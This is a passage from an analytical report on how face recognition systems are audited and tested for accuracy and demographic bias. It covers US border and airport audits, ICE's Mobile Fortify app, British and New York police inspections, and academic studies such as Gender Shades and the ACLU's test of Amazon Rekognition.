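It is harder to decide what to compare this figure with. Police do not pick people at random, and more than half the checks concerned someone suspected of a crime, unlawfully at large or in breach of bail. About one in ten was for a suspected missing person, and roughly once a fortnight officers used the software to identify a dead body. Arrests may be a closer comparison. Ethnic minorities made up 11% of people arrested in the area, and on that basis they were still about two and a half times as likely to be checked. But if officers are also too quick to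 arrest people from minorities, this comparison will understate the problem.

The officer decides whom to photograph before the search begins, so the 24% would be the same even if the algorithm made no errors. These figures are therefore not evidence that the software makes mistakes. South Wales Police accepted that the figures "raise concerns about disproportionality" and said it was reviewing its approach, but stressed that the number of searches was small and that each depended on the circumstances.

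In London, the dispute over exposure is about where police send the camera vans. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, warned in a February 2026 report that live recognition disproportionately affects Black and brown communities (London Assembly, *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*, 2026). The Met says it sends the cameras to areas with more crime. Both can be true, and a count of who walks past the cameras would show how unequal the exposure is. The South Wales figures exist because officers recorded the people they selected, whereas a live camera scans everyone and keeps no record of most of them.

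## Audits of face recognition at US borders and airports

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has a list of the people expected at an airport departure gate, whereas police using street cameras have no such list of passers-by. CBP can therefore count the travellers its system fails to recognise in real use. Federal auditors have reviewed CBP's face recognition several times since 2018, with access to records that academics and campaigners cannot see.

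### What federal auditors can do

Each large federal department has an inspector general, who leads auditors and investigators inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the department's head. The president appoints inspectors general with the Senate's approval and can dismiss them. By law, inspectors general can see their department's records and subpoena documents from outside companies.

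The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is an agency of Congress and works mostly at the request of its members. Its head serves a single 15-year term, which makes it harder for any one administration to pressure GAO. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue an agency that withholds them.

Neither auditor can order an agency to change anything. They make recommendations, which the agency accepts or rejects, and then follow up. In 2026 DHS accepted six of GAO's seven recommendations on body cameras for immigration officers but rejected a call for further controls, such as automatic activation (Kimery 2026, *DHS rejects automatic activation of ICE body cameras despite GAO warning*).

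An agency can also claim more progress than its auditors accept. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, former DHS secretary Kristi Noem testified under oath that the department had implemented every recommendation in a classified audit of airport screening. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, contradicted her in a March memo to TSA.

### The 2018 audit of airport exit checks

CBP has to confirm that foreign visitors leave the country so that it can identify those who overstay. In 2017 it tested face recognition at departure gates in nine airports. For each flight, the system built a small gallery from passport, visa and border photos of the listed passengers, then compared each boarding passenger's face with it. *Progress Made, but CBP Faces Challenges Implementing a Biometric Capability* (2018), a report by the DHS Office of Inspector General, examined how far the pilot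 had progressed and whether it helped DHS verify departures. The auditors analysed CBP's data and watched 12 flights board at four airports.

CBP's headline figure was a 98% match rate, but this counted only passengers who had both a photo from the gate and a photo in the gallery. From August to December 2017 the system confirmed the identity of only 85% of all passengers in the pilot. The figures for December show where it lost the others. Cameras failed to photograph 15% of passengers, about 1% had no photo in the gallery, and the software matched 98.1% of the rest:

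0.85 × 0.99 × 0.981 ≈ 82.6%

That is almost exactly the 82.7% that CBP confirmed that month, so the matching software caused only about a tenth of the failures. Most of the others happened because cameras lost their wireless connection, officers were busy elsewhere or airlines skipped the check to leave on time. At Dulles airport, near Washington, one camera needed five restarts while a single flight was boarding, and more than 40 people boarded without the face check. In December the share of passengers the cameras missed ranged from 1.9% in Miami to 26% in Boston.

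The auditors also reported which passengers failed to match. The table's middle row and last column are calculated from their figures for the youngest and oldest passengers.

| Age | Share of passengers | Share of failed matches | Failure rate relative to middle group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 29 | 18% | 36% | 2.9 times |
| 29 to 70 | 78% | 54% | 1 |
| Over 70 | 4% | 10% | 3.6 times |

If the software failed to match 2% of passengers overall, it failed to match about 4% of the youngest group, 5% of the oldest and 1.4% of everyone else. The pilot excluded children under 14 and adults over 79, so the figures don't cover them.

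US citizens had the lowest confirmation rate of any nationality and were up to six times as likely as foreigners to be rejected. The auditors said this was because the government held fewer photos of citizens, who renew their passports only once every ten years, than of foreign visitors. Among foreigners, Mexicans and Canadians had the lowest match rates, and they too had fewer photos on file. CBP said part of the age gap arose because a young person's face can change a good deal in the years after a passport photo.

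These explanations are plausible, but much of the reasoning came from CBP, and the auditors don't describe any test of it. They could have compared citizens and foreigners whose gallery photos were equally recent, to see whether the age of the photos explained the gap or the algorithm might be at fault. The analysis of passenger groups also covered only age and nationality, not race or sex.

The inspector general made five recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. They included adding network capacity and finding a way to stop airlines from bypassing the check. The third was for CBP to refine the algorithm to get "the highest possible passenger match rate", with allowances for the age and quality of photos. It set no limit on false matches, although the auditors noted that lowering the threshold to help some age groups could increase them. CBP put its false positive rate at 0.03%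 in December 2017. The auditors reproduced that figure from CBP's data but did not break it down by group.

### GAO's 2020 review

GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) examined where CBP and TSA used the technology, whether they protected travellers' privacy and how well CBP had checked its system's accuracy. Auditors read programme documents, interviewed officials and visited three airports, a seaport and a land crossing. The accuracy figures came from a test that a separate CBP division ran in May and June 2019.

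| Measure | CBP's requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers correctly matched, of those photographed | At least 90% | 98% |
| Travellers matched to someone else | At most 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| Travellers photographed | At least 97% | About 80% |

Together, the first and third results mean that the system confirmed about 78% of the travellers it was supposed to check. The problems with the cameras had continued despite the inspector general's recommendations. In December 2017, the cameras had photographed about 85% of passengers. Some were out of order or wrongly set up, and airline staff let some people, including families and people in wheelchairs, skip them to save time.

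The false match rate of about 1 in 11,000 probably understates the risk from impostors, because it appears to cover ordinary travellers whom the system confused with others on their flight, not people using a look-alike's passport.

GAO staff watched five flights, and on one of them the system failed to match about a quarter of the passengers, even after repeated attempts. CBP traced the problem to the cameras and lighting at the gate, and found similar failures on other flights from the same airport. CBP had not noticed these failures because it reviewed only two randomly chosen flights per airport each week. If a fault affects one flight in ten at an airport, there is an 81% chance that a week's sample will miss it, and a 43% chance that four weeks of samples will.

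CBP told GAO that its own analysis had found a "negligible" effect of demographics on accuracy. CBP had data on travellers' age, sex and nationality but not their race, so it could not rule out racial differences. In December 2018 CBP had asked NIST to study an algorithm similar to the one CBP used. The pandemic delayed that study, which was still under way when GAO reported.

The review also shows how an agency can pass a test by changing the criteria for passing. DHS's director of testing concluded in December 2019 that the exit system brought no clear, measurable benefit to CBP's work at airports. The system would normally have been rated "not operationally effective". But the director thought better departure records might help CBP find overstayers later, and created a new rating, "potential to be operationally effective". DHS approved full deployment the same month.

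GAO made five recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. Three concerned privacy, one was for a plan to photograph the required share of travellers, and one was for alerts when performance fell below the minimum. GAO testified to Congress in July 2022 that DHS had implemented two, on the completeness of privacy notices and on performance alerts. NIST had finished its study a year earlier.

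CBP responded to the missed photos by removing the 97% requirement from its draft rules. Officials said they had written the requirement when CBP might have run the cameras itself, but airlines now ran them voluntarily and CBP lacked the staff to supervise every gate. Those are fair reasons to doubt that CBP could have met the target. But removing it left outsiders with no standard for judging a system that missed one traveller in five and that CBP had already deployed at 32 airports.

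### A data breach and an audit of procedures

GAO also described a 2019 breach in which hackers stole traveller photos that a CBP subcontractor had copied to its own network without permission. According to GAO, CBP said it had found no evidence that photos from the pilot site were among the files posted on the dark web. Later in the same month as GAO's report, DHS OIG (2020) reported that the breach had compromised about 184,000 images from the pilot and that at least 19 had appeared on the dark web. GAO still repeated CBP's account in its 2022 testimony. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, which shows the risk of relying on an agency's description of its own failure.

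CBP agreed with the inspector general's three recommendations on the breach. The audit covered information security, so it does not show whether the software recognises some groups better than others.

In 2022 the inspector general audited airports again, in report OIG-22-48. According to the DHS OIG listing, the aim was to determine how far CBP follows its own procedures for resolving "facial biometric discrepancies", such as a traveller whose face does not match the photo on file. The auditors found that CBP complied, and they made no recommendations.

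Whether officers follow the steps for resolving discrepancies matters to travellers, because a careful officer can stop a false non-match from causing a missed flight. But officers could follow every step even if the software sent them one group five times as often as another. To detect that difference, an audit would need to count discrepancies by group. It would also need to test whether officers resolve them correctly, as well as whether they follow the steps.

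### The airport audit that senators requested

In November 2024, a bipartisan group of senators asked the inspector general to examine TSA's face recognition, including its errors across demographic groups (Bielby, 2025, *US Inspector General to audit TSA's use of facial recognition technology*). The audit began in early 2025. The inspector general told lawmakers the audit would assess whether the system improves security while protecting privacy (Biometric Update, *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*).

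The inspector general released the report, OIG-26-27, on 15 September 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Four Audits, One Camera, and the Grade TSA Won't Show You* (2026) gives the fullest account. Auditors ran covert tests at checkpoints to see whether the technology catches fake IDs and people of interest to the authorities. They made six recommendations on this part of the audit. TSA accepted five and refused one, and two were still unresolved when the report appeared. The details are classified or otherwise withheld.

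This is a significant loss because the department's own trials provided little information about impostors. Covert tests could provide some, though probably not for separate demographic groups. If a hundred testers carried false documents and the system caught them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and the upper limit for any subgroup would be higher.

DHS has a reasonable case for keeping false match rates by group secret, because criminals could learn from them whose stolen passports are easiest to use. The case for keeping false rejection rates secret is much weaker, since knowing that the system often rejects genuine travellers of a certain age or race does little to help an impostor. Accounts of the public report mention neither kind of error rate by group, so the senators' question apparently remains unanswered in public.

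The published part concerns data. Kimery (2026) reported in *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* that the company that supplies TSA's ID checker could extract images of passports and driving licences during repairs and upgrades without TSA's knowledge. According to Bureaucracy Times, TSA had no log of what left the system and could not confirm that the company deleted it. TSA accepted all three recommendations on this problem, one of which was still unresolved. In *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope and Ladun (2026) quote the inspector general's description of a "significant weakness" in protecting passengers' privacy.

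### Where the auditors got their accuracy figures

There is better evidence that federal auditors rely on others for accuracy figures than that they mostly check whether staff follow procedures.

| Audit | Main question | Source of accuracy figures | Published error rates by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general, 2018 | Progress of airport exit checks | CBP's data, which auditors recalculated | Age and nationality |
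| GAO, 2020 | Deployment, privacy and performance | CBP's own test | None |
| Inspector general, 2020 | How a data breach happened | None | None |
| Inspector general, 2022 | Whether CBP followed its procedures | Outside the stated aim | None known |
| Inspector general, 2026 | Security and privacy at checkpoints | Auditors' covert tests, unpublished | None known |

The 2022 audit examined only whether staff followed procedures, though much of GAO's review also compared CBP's conduct with privacy rules. The 2018 audit and the rest of GAO's review assessed whether the system met its goals, and both found serious failures that a high match rate had hidden.

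The auditors relied heavily on CBP's data to assess accuracy. Recalculating a match rate from that data can catch an arithmetic error or a misleading denominator, and the 85% figure shows the value of doing so. But it cannot reveal a false match that CBP recorded as correct. To find such errors, auditors would need to establish travellers' identities independently or send people of known identity through the gates, as the covert testers did in 2026.

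According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found in 2024 that face recognition had become more accurate in the laboratory, but that almost nobody had rigorously studied how it performs in the field across demographic groups. In May 2025, staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended independent public audits of TSA's system and tests of accuracy across demographic groups before deployment. It is unclear whether GAO carried out the review of TSA that House Republicans requested in January 2025.

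### Mobile Fortify

While the auditors were studying face recognition at airports, DHS began using it on the streets. Mobile Fortify, the phone app that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to scan faces, became publicly known in June 2025. It repurposes a system that DHS ordinarily uses on people entering or leaving the country, according to Reason's *How DHS Facial Recognition Tech Spread to ICE Enforcement*. Officers have used it on suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

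DHS keeps photos taken with ICE's face recognition app for 15 years, regardless of citizenship, according to a DHS document reported in 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. In November 2025, a coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center called the app's use reckless and asked DHS to end it immediately (EPIC, 2025). That month, CBP gave state and local police a face recognition app, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

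Gallery size is another reason why accuracy figures from airports are a poor guide to the app's accuracy. At a gate, the system searches a few hundred photos of people expected on one flight. One database behind the app holds records on more than 270 million people, according to Biometric Update's *New ICE mobile app pushes biometric policing onto American streets*, and Bloomberg puts the government's total at over 1.2 billion face images. Under the gallery formula, a system that keeps false positives to one search in a hundred needs a false match rate of about 1 in 30,000 with 300 photos in the gallery, and about 1 in 27 billion with 270 million. This comparison is rough because the app may search only part of the database and modern search algorithms do not always follow the formula.

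*ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting by the campaign group Ban the Cams, identifies the developer as NEC. NEC's good result in NIST's 2019 study came from searches of police mugshots, so it offers some reassurance about the software but very little about how it performs on a phone photo of someone in a car.

The app also doesn't verify identity, although DHS has repeatedly presented it as a tool for identifying people, according to the WIRED extract in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*. It produces leads that an officer must check. An officer who trusts a false lead may detain the wrong person.

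The 2018 audit suggests that US citizens might be most exposed to that mistake. CBP held fewer photos of citizens than of foreign visitors at the time, so a citizen stopped in the street may be more likely than a visa holder to be missing from the gallery and to match only a stranger. The database would also contain more look-alikes for a citizen who shares an ancestry with many foreign visitors. DHS may since have added enough passport photos to close the gap, but nobody outside the department can check without test results by citizenship and origin.

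No error rate for the app appears to be public, either overall or for any demographic group, and neither the inspector general nor GAO appears to have published an audit of its accuracy. The inspector general's audit of DHS's use of AI came out in early 2025, before the app was known. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the audit found that DHS had initially left 66 uses of AI, including ICE's face recognition, out of mandatory reporting.

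In February 2026 GAO found that DHS's new inventory of AI systems contained the required information. But the entries give little detail about how immigration enforcement tools perform, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. An agency can therefore meet the inventory requirement without showing that a tool works.

Another possible reviewer, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, has lost most of its capacity under the Trump administration, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. The inspector general and GAO still have the legal right to request the app's search records. Auditors could then compare each match with the identity officers later established from fingerprints or documents. They would miss errors that nobody discovered, but they could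 produce the first public estimate of how often the app misidentifies people.

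## Inspections of police face recognition in Britain and New York

Since 2025, inspectors and regulators have examined how British police forces run face searches and what officers do with the results, a kind of scrutiny that Mobile Fortify has not yet received. New York's police inspector general reported on the same subject in November 2026. Inspectors can look at policies, training, records and individual cases, so they can see what happens after the software returns a face, which the National Physical Laboratory's tests do not cover.

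### The inspectorate's report on searches of stored images

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) inspects police forces in England and Wales. The Home Office asked it to examine retrospective searches after the laboratory found that the national database's software produced more false matches for Black people and women. In its summary of the laboratory's results, the Home Office said that police chiefs supported an inspection and that the Forensic Science Regulator would assist. It also said the police were confident that their training, processes and working practices protected the public from the bias. The laboratory tested only the software, so it could not check that claim.

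The inspectorate's report of November 2026, which covers police forces and the National Crime Agency, contradicts that claim. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary of the findings by the face recognition vendor CaraComp, officers in some cases relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough checks. "Some cases" could mean a few careless investigations or a widespread habit. Either way, the Home Office can no longer assume that a human check takes place just because the rules require one.

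A careful check also wouldn't necessarily make the error rates equal. If reviewers rejected nine in ten false candidates from each group, the laboratory's false positive identification rate (FPIR) at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.4% to about 0.04% for Black men. Far fewer people would come under suspicion, but the ratio between the groups would not change.

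Inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photos that they should have deleted. A laboratory that builds its own gallery could not discover this. Keeping the photos breaches people's privacy and affects accuracy, because under the gallery formula each extra photo adds another chance of a false match. If a tenth of the photos should have been deleted, and the people in them resemble the rest of the gallery in age, sex and ethnicity, about a tenth of false matches will fall on people whose photos the police had no right to search.

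CaraComp also reports that police do not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why, and that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The inspectors probably took the finding on bias from the laboratory, because measuring it themselves would have required a record of who each wrongly flagged person was. The finding therefore shouldn't count as a second, independent measurement.

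The same inspectorate had encouraged forces in 2025 to use these searches more, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, but it is unclear whether they had told the inspectors. Retrospective searches rose by about 15%, from 252,798 in 2024, according to POST, to 291,341 in the year to 31 March 2026, according to the inspectorate.

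### What a 74% match rate can mean

Of those 291,341 searches, 74% returned at least one possible match. That figure includes searches whether or not they returned the right person, so it is not a success rate.

Suppose that a share p of searches are for people who are in the database, and that the software always finds them. The remaining searches return someone only by mistake, at the false positive identification rate. Then

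0.74 = p + (1 − p) × FPIR

Very different situations satisfy this equation.

| Share of searches for people in the database | FPIR needed to reach 74% | Searches a year that return only strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 13% | About 12,000 |
| 50% | 48% | About 70,000 |
| 20% | 68% | About 157,000 |

All of these rates are plausible. The laboratory measured an FPIR of 13% at a threshold of 0.75 and 33% at 0.70, with a gallery about a hundredth the size of the national database. The 74% figure is therefore almost no guide to how often police received the right name.

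It is also higher than the 56% that police recorded in 2024, before they briefly raised the threshold. Forces may have chosen better images or lowered the threshold, or the new total may include searches of local systems that have no threshold and always return someone. Without knowing the cause, nobody can tell whether the increase is an improvement.

A Scottish review counted something closer to correct matches and got a very different figure, 2% of searches. *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*, published in March 2025 by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner and Scotland's police inspectorate, covers 4,006 searches by Police Scotland of two UK databases, the Police National Database and the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID). The reviewers found evidence of 57 positive matches or leads from the first and 24 positive matches or media verifications from the second, 81 in total.

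If the software had also returned a face in 74% of the Scottish searches, it would have done so in about 37 searches for each positive match. This comparison is only illustrative, since the databases and counting methods differ, but it shows that "possible matches" may greatly outnumber useful ones.

The 2% figure may be too low. Computer Weekly, citing the review, reported that Police Scotland did not collect or analyse specific data on how effective the searches were, so officers may have made some matches that were not counted. The force also had no specific policy on retrospective image searches.

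Searches with a low match rate can still be useful. The reviewers credited face matching in CAID with some benefit to investigations of online child sexual abuse and to the wellbeing of the staff who work on them. One correct match in such a case could justify many searches that find nobody. To judge whether it does, police would also need to know how often the other searches led officers to the wrong person.

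### The data protection regulator's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audits police forces' compliance with data protection law. It chose to audit early adopters of face recognition, starting with South Wales Police and Gwent Police, to get firm assurances that forces governed the technology properly and used personal information lawfully (ICO (2025)).

The summary of that first audit was published in August 2025. It stated how urgent each recommendation was and whether it concerned live or retrospective use, but gave no specifics, according to Computer Weekly. South Wales Police welcomed the audit as independent assurance of how far the two forces complied with the law. It also said its use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and had produced no false alerts for several years.

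A finding that a force handles data lawfully doesn't establish these claims about errors. The claim about arrests can cover only the mistakes the force knows about. The claim about false alerts concerns live cameras, so it doesn't cover people whom officers wrongly pick out from a list of stored photos.

The audit covered retrospective as well as live use, but the regulator did not learn of the bias in the national database's software until late November 2025, three months after publishing the summary. Auditors with wide access to a force's files can still miss an important test result if nobody tells them it exists.

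The ICO went on to audit live use at Essex Police and retrospective use at Leicestershire Police, which was not using live cameras at the time. In August 2026 it published the lessons from its audits of five forces. It found that forces met the expected standards in some areas but that "compliance remains inconsistent overall", as Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports. The regulator wanted forces to improve in several areas:

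- senior oversight, accountability and staff training
- staff's understanding of their own roles
- records of what personal information forces use, where it comes from and who receives it
- the sources of images for retrospective searches, and how long forces keep them
- checks on accuracy, and steps to reduce the risk of bias

Forces accepted 107 recommendations in full or in part. HMICFRS reported several of the same problems three months later, including weak records and overlong retention. This agreement makes both sets of findings more credible.

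The call for checks on accuracy and bias came six years after the ruling in *Bridges* had made checking for bias a legal duty.

Compliance was better for live than for retrospective use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Visibility may explain part of the difference, since public attention has gone mainly to live use. Police use live cameras openly, from marked vans, and campaigners turn up to watch, whereas an officer can run a retrospective search without the person in the photo ever finding out. Live cameras are also less widespread. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using them, according to POST, while forces across the UK run retrospective searches.

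Five forces are a small sample, and the regulator did not pick them at random. Early adopters have had longer to write policies and train staff, so newer users may do worse.

### Unchecked searches in New York

The inspector general for the New York City Police Department (NYPD) issued a report on 17 November 2026. According to *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), by the vendor CaraComp, the department ran about 26,000 face recognition searches with gaps in oversight. CaraComp puts the unchecked share at a third, which would be nearly 8,700 searches, though its headline could be taken to mean that none were checked.

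The share of unchecked searches measures how well staff follow the rules, and only indirectly how many people they misidentify. An analyst may skip a step and still identify the right person, and a supervisor may approve a wrong match after a glance.

If the department's records also contained outcomes, an auditor could compare how often matches proved wrong among the 8,700 unchecked searches and the 17,300 others. Both groups are large enough to reveal a difference of one percentage point in error rates, which the volunteer trials in Maryland were too small to detect. The main problem would be that staff may skip checks in urgent or easy cases, so the auditor would have to compare searches of similar difficulty.

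### Mistakes that nobody records

The same missing information limits all of these inspections. If an officer rules out a suspect without recording that the match was wrong, the file looks much like that of any other unsuccessful lead. An inspector can see that checks were minimal but cannot tell how many people came under suspicion as a result, or whether they were disproportionately Black.

Arrest records are only a partial substitute. In 2026 a member of the public asked Greater Manchester Police how many arrests had followed a face match, how many of those ended in no further action, a charge or a conviction, and how many people had complained of misidentification. These are sensible questions, but the answers would not give an error rate. Police drop cases for many reasons besides a wrong match. Complaints come only from people who know a face search led officers to them. Arrest figures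 also omit anyone police questioned but did not arrest.

A better record would give the threshold and the candidates for each search, which candidate the reviewer chose, and whom the investigation eventually identified. It would also need to mark unresolved cases, because counting them as correct would understate the system's errors. Counting them all as wrong would exaggerate those errors, as happened with the unverified alerts in the Met's early trials.

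Inspectors could trace the outcomes of a sample of searches rather than all of them, but a simple random sample would include too few people from small groups. In the laboratory's model of police searches, Black women made up about 1% of the people searched for. At that rate, 291,341 searches would include about 2,900 for Black women, but a random sample of 1,000 would include only about ten. Inspectors could estimate the error rate for Black women by sampling more of those searches.

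Auditors should also sample by the demographic group of the person the software suggested, since Black women made up 9% of the top-ranked false candidates in the same model. An audit that recorded only the ethnicity of the person in the CCTV still would miss many of these errors.

### The government's plan for a statute and a single oversight body

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would replace what it called a patchwork of legal requirements with a specific law. The main measures appear in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026):

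- Police use must be intelligence-led and proportionate, and limited to cases where officers believe wanted people could be present in an area.
- Any technology that police use must undergo rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- A new watchdog will advise on standards and scrutinise police use. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology.
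- Police will have to follow a statutory code of practice, and businesses such as shops will have a separate one.

The plan follows a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The government also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law will extend to other public bodies and to similar technologies, and the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight roles.

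Compulsory testing would help, but it would not have prevented the problem with the national database, where police chiefs knew the test results and still returned to the lower threshold. Testing protects people only if someone outside the police can require a safe setting. The announcement doesn't specify how large a difference between groups would count as a failure, or whether forces would have to send their results to the watchdog. The code of practice could settle both points.

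The condition about wanted people being present in an area makes sense for live cameras but has little bearing on retrospective searches. HMICFRS found that officers relied too much on possible matches from those searches, and the ICO found weaker compliance there. Rules for retrospective searches would have to cover image quality, corroboration and the recording of wrong matches.

The government also says that from 2027 forces can adopt a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which it describes as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". This is presumably Idemia's algorithm, and the laboratory's results for it support "without bias" only at suitable thresholds. If forces keep the old software until 2027, they will have used it for more than two years after their leaders learned of its bias.

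The British government has spent £11 million to triple the number of live face recognition vans. If each van scans as many faces as before and the error rate stays the same, the number of false alerts from vans will triple too. The extra scans would also provide more data on who triggers them, if police publish it.

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan, and the new body is meant to build on his work. He has watched live deployments and seen forces work in different ways, which a single code could correct. But in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he said the proposals lacked detail on how police would judge necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable, and which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself. He also asked whether the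 new body would have enough money and expertise to carry out audits. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new rules.

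## Tests by academics and campaigners

Unlike inspectors, academics and campaigners cannot demand a police force's records, but they can buy online access to commercial face software, run photos through it and publish the results, naming the company. Two of the most influential tests of face software, both published in 2018, began this way.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female. They did not test face recognition, so they measured no false matches or missed matches. Raji, Gebru and colleagues noted in *Saving Face* (2020) that several legislative proposals on face recognition nonetheless relied on the study.

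In two existing sets of test photos, about 80% and 86% of the people were lighter-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the lightest three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the share of each group whose sex the product guessed wrongly.

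| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The study's abstract reports error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, where random guessing would give 50%. The first figure is IBM's and the second is Face++'s, but the gap within each product is about as large.

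The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the result. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose photos were more uniform. Microsoft's product misjudged 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, though the group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to rule out an error rate of around 10% for them.

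The pattern has held up on other photos. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* tested products from Amazon and Microsoft and an open-source classifier on a different collection, and all three were least accurate for African-American women. The cause is less certain. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of appearance that were rare in the training data. However, *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) reports that another researcher later found that skin type by itself had minimal effect.

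### Whether publicity made the companies improve

Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through new versions of the three products in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

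| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |

There is good evidence that the first study prompted at least some of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft referred to it when they announced their new versions, and errors fell most for darker-skinned women, the group it had highlighted. But the researchers had sent the paper privately to all three companies in December 2017, and IBM had updated results ready when the study became public two months later. The prospect of publicity may therefore have been enough to make IBM act.

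The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it seems because nobody had run these portraits through their products in 2017, so Raji and Buolamwini could not say how much either company had improved. The researchers had also picked the original three companies partly for their size and market share, rather than at random.

A later test, by Raji and colleagues in October 2019, looks more like a before-and-after comparison for Amazon. It covered three companies and used photos of 80 celebrities. Amazon's largest gap between groups in accuracy at guessing sex was now 0.5 percentage points, while the gap for Clarifai, which no earlier study had named, was 19.1. But Amazon said it had made significant improvements in November 2018, two months before the re-audit appeared. The re-audit's publication therefore cannot have caused those improvements, though earlier criticism may have.

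The celebrity test also suggests that companies fix the errors that outsiders measure. When the same products estimated people's ages, the gaps for Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points. Neither company had faced a public audit of that task.

Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, replied to the re-audit in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. It correctly objected that guessing sex is a separate feature from recognising faces. It also said the researchers had used an outdated version, but that version was on sale when they tested it. Amazon said its own test on more than 12,000 photos found no significant difference in accuracy across six ethnic groups. It also searched a million faces for parliamentarians' photos and found no false positives at a setting of 99%. The reply didn't include the number of genuine matches the software missed at that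 setting.

Choosing which answers to count can change a result as much as a new algorithm can. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it counted only answers to which its software gave a confidence score above 99%. The re-audit found an error rate of 17%.

### The ACLU's search of Congress

*Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes an ACLU test of face identification that cost $12.33. The ACLU loaded 25,000 public arrest photos into Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, and searched them for every member of Congress. At Amazon's default setting, Rekognition matched 28 of the 535 members to other people's arrest photos.

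This is a false positive identification rate of 5.2%. Under the gallery formula, it implies a false match rate of about 1 in 470,000, so the software rarely made a mistake on any one pair of photos. But with ten times as many arrest photos and the same false match rate, it would wrongly flag about 42% of members.

People of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches but only 20% of Congress. If that means 11 of the 28, chance alone would produce a share at least that large about 1.5% of the time. The racial makeup of the arrest photos, which Snow doesn't give, may explain part of the disparity. *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) tested the effect of gallery makeup by comparing balanced galleries with galleries in which one group made up 75% or 90% of the people. Women had more false matches than men when the gallery was balanced. The gap widened when the gallery was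 mostly women, and men had more false matches when it was mostly men. The ACLU could have separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the gallery by repeating its search with equal numbers of arrest photos from each group.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reports a spokesperson as saying that the default threshold of 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals", but that police should use at least 95%. Amazon raised its recommended threshold to 99% almost immediately, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018).

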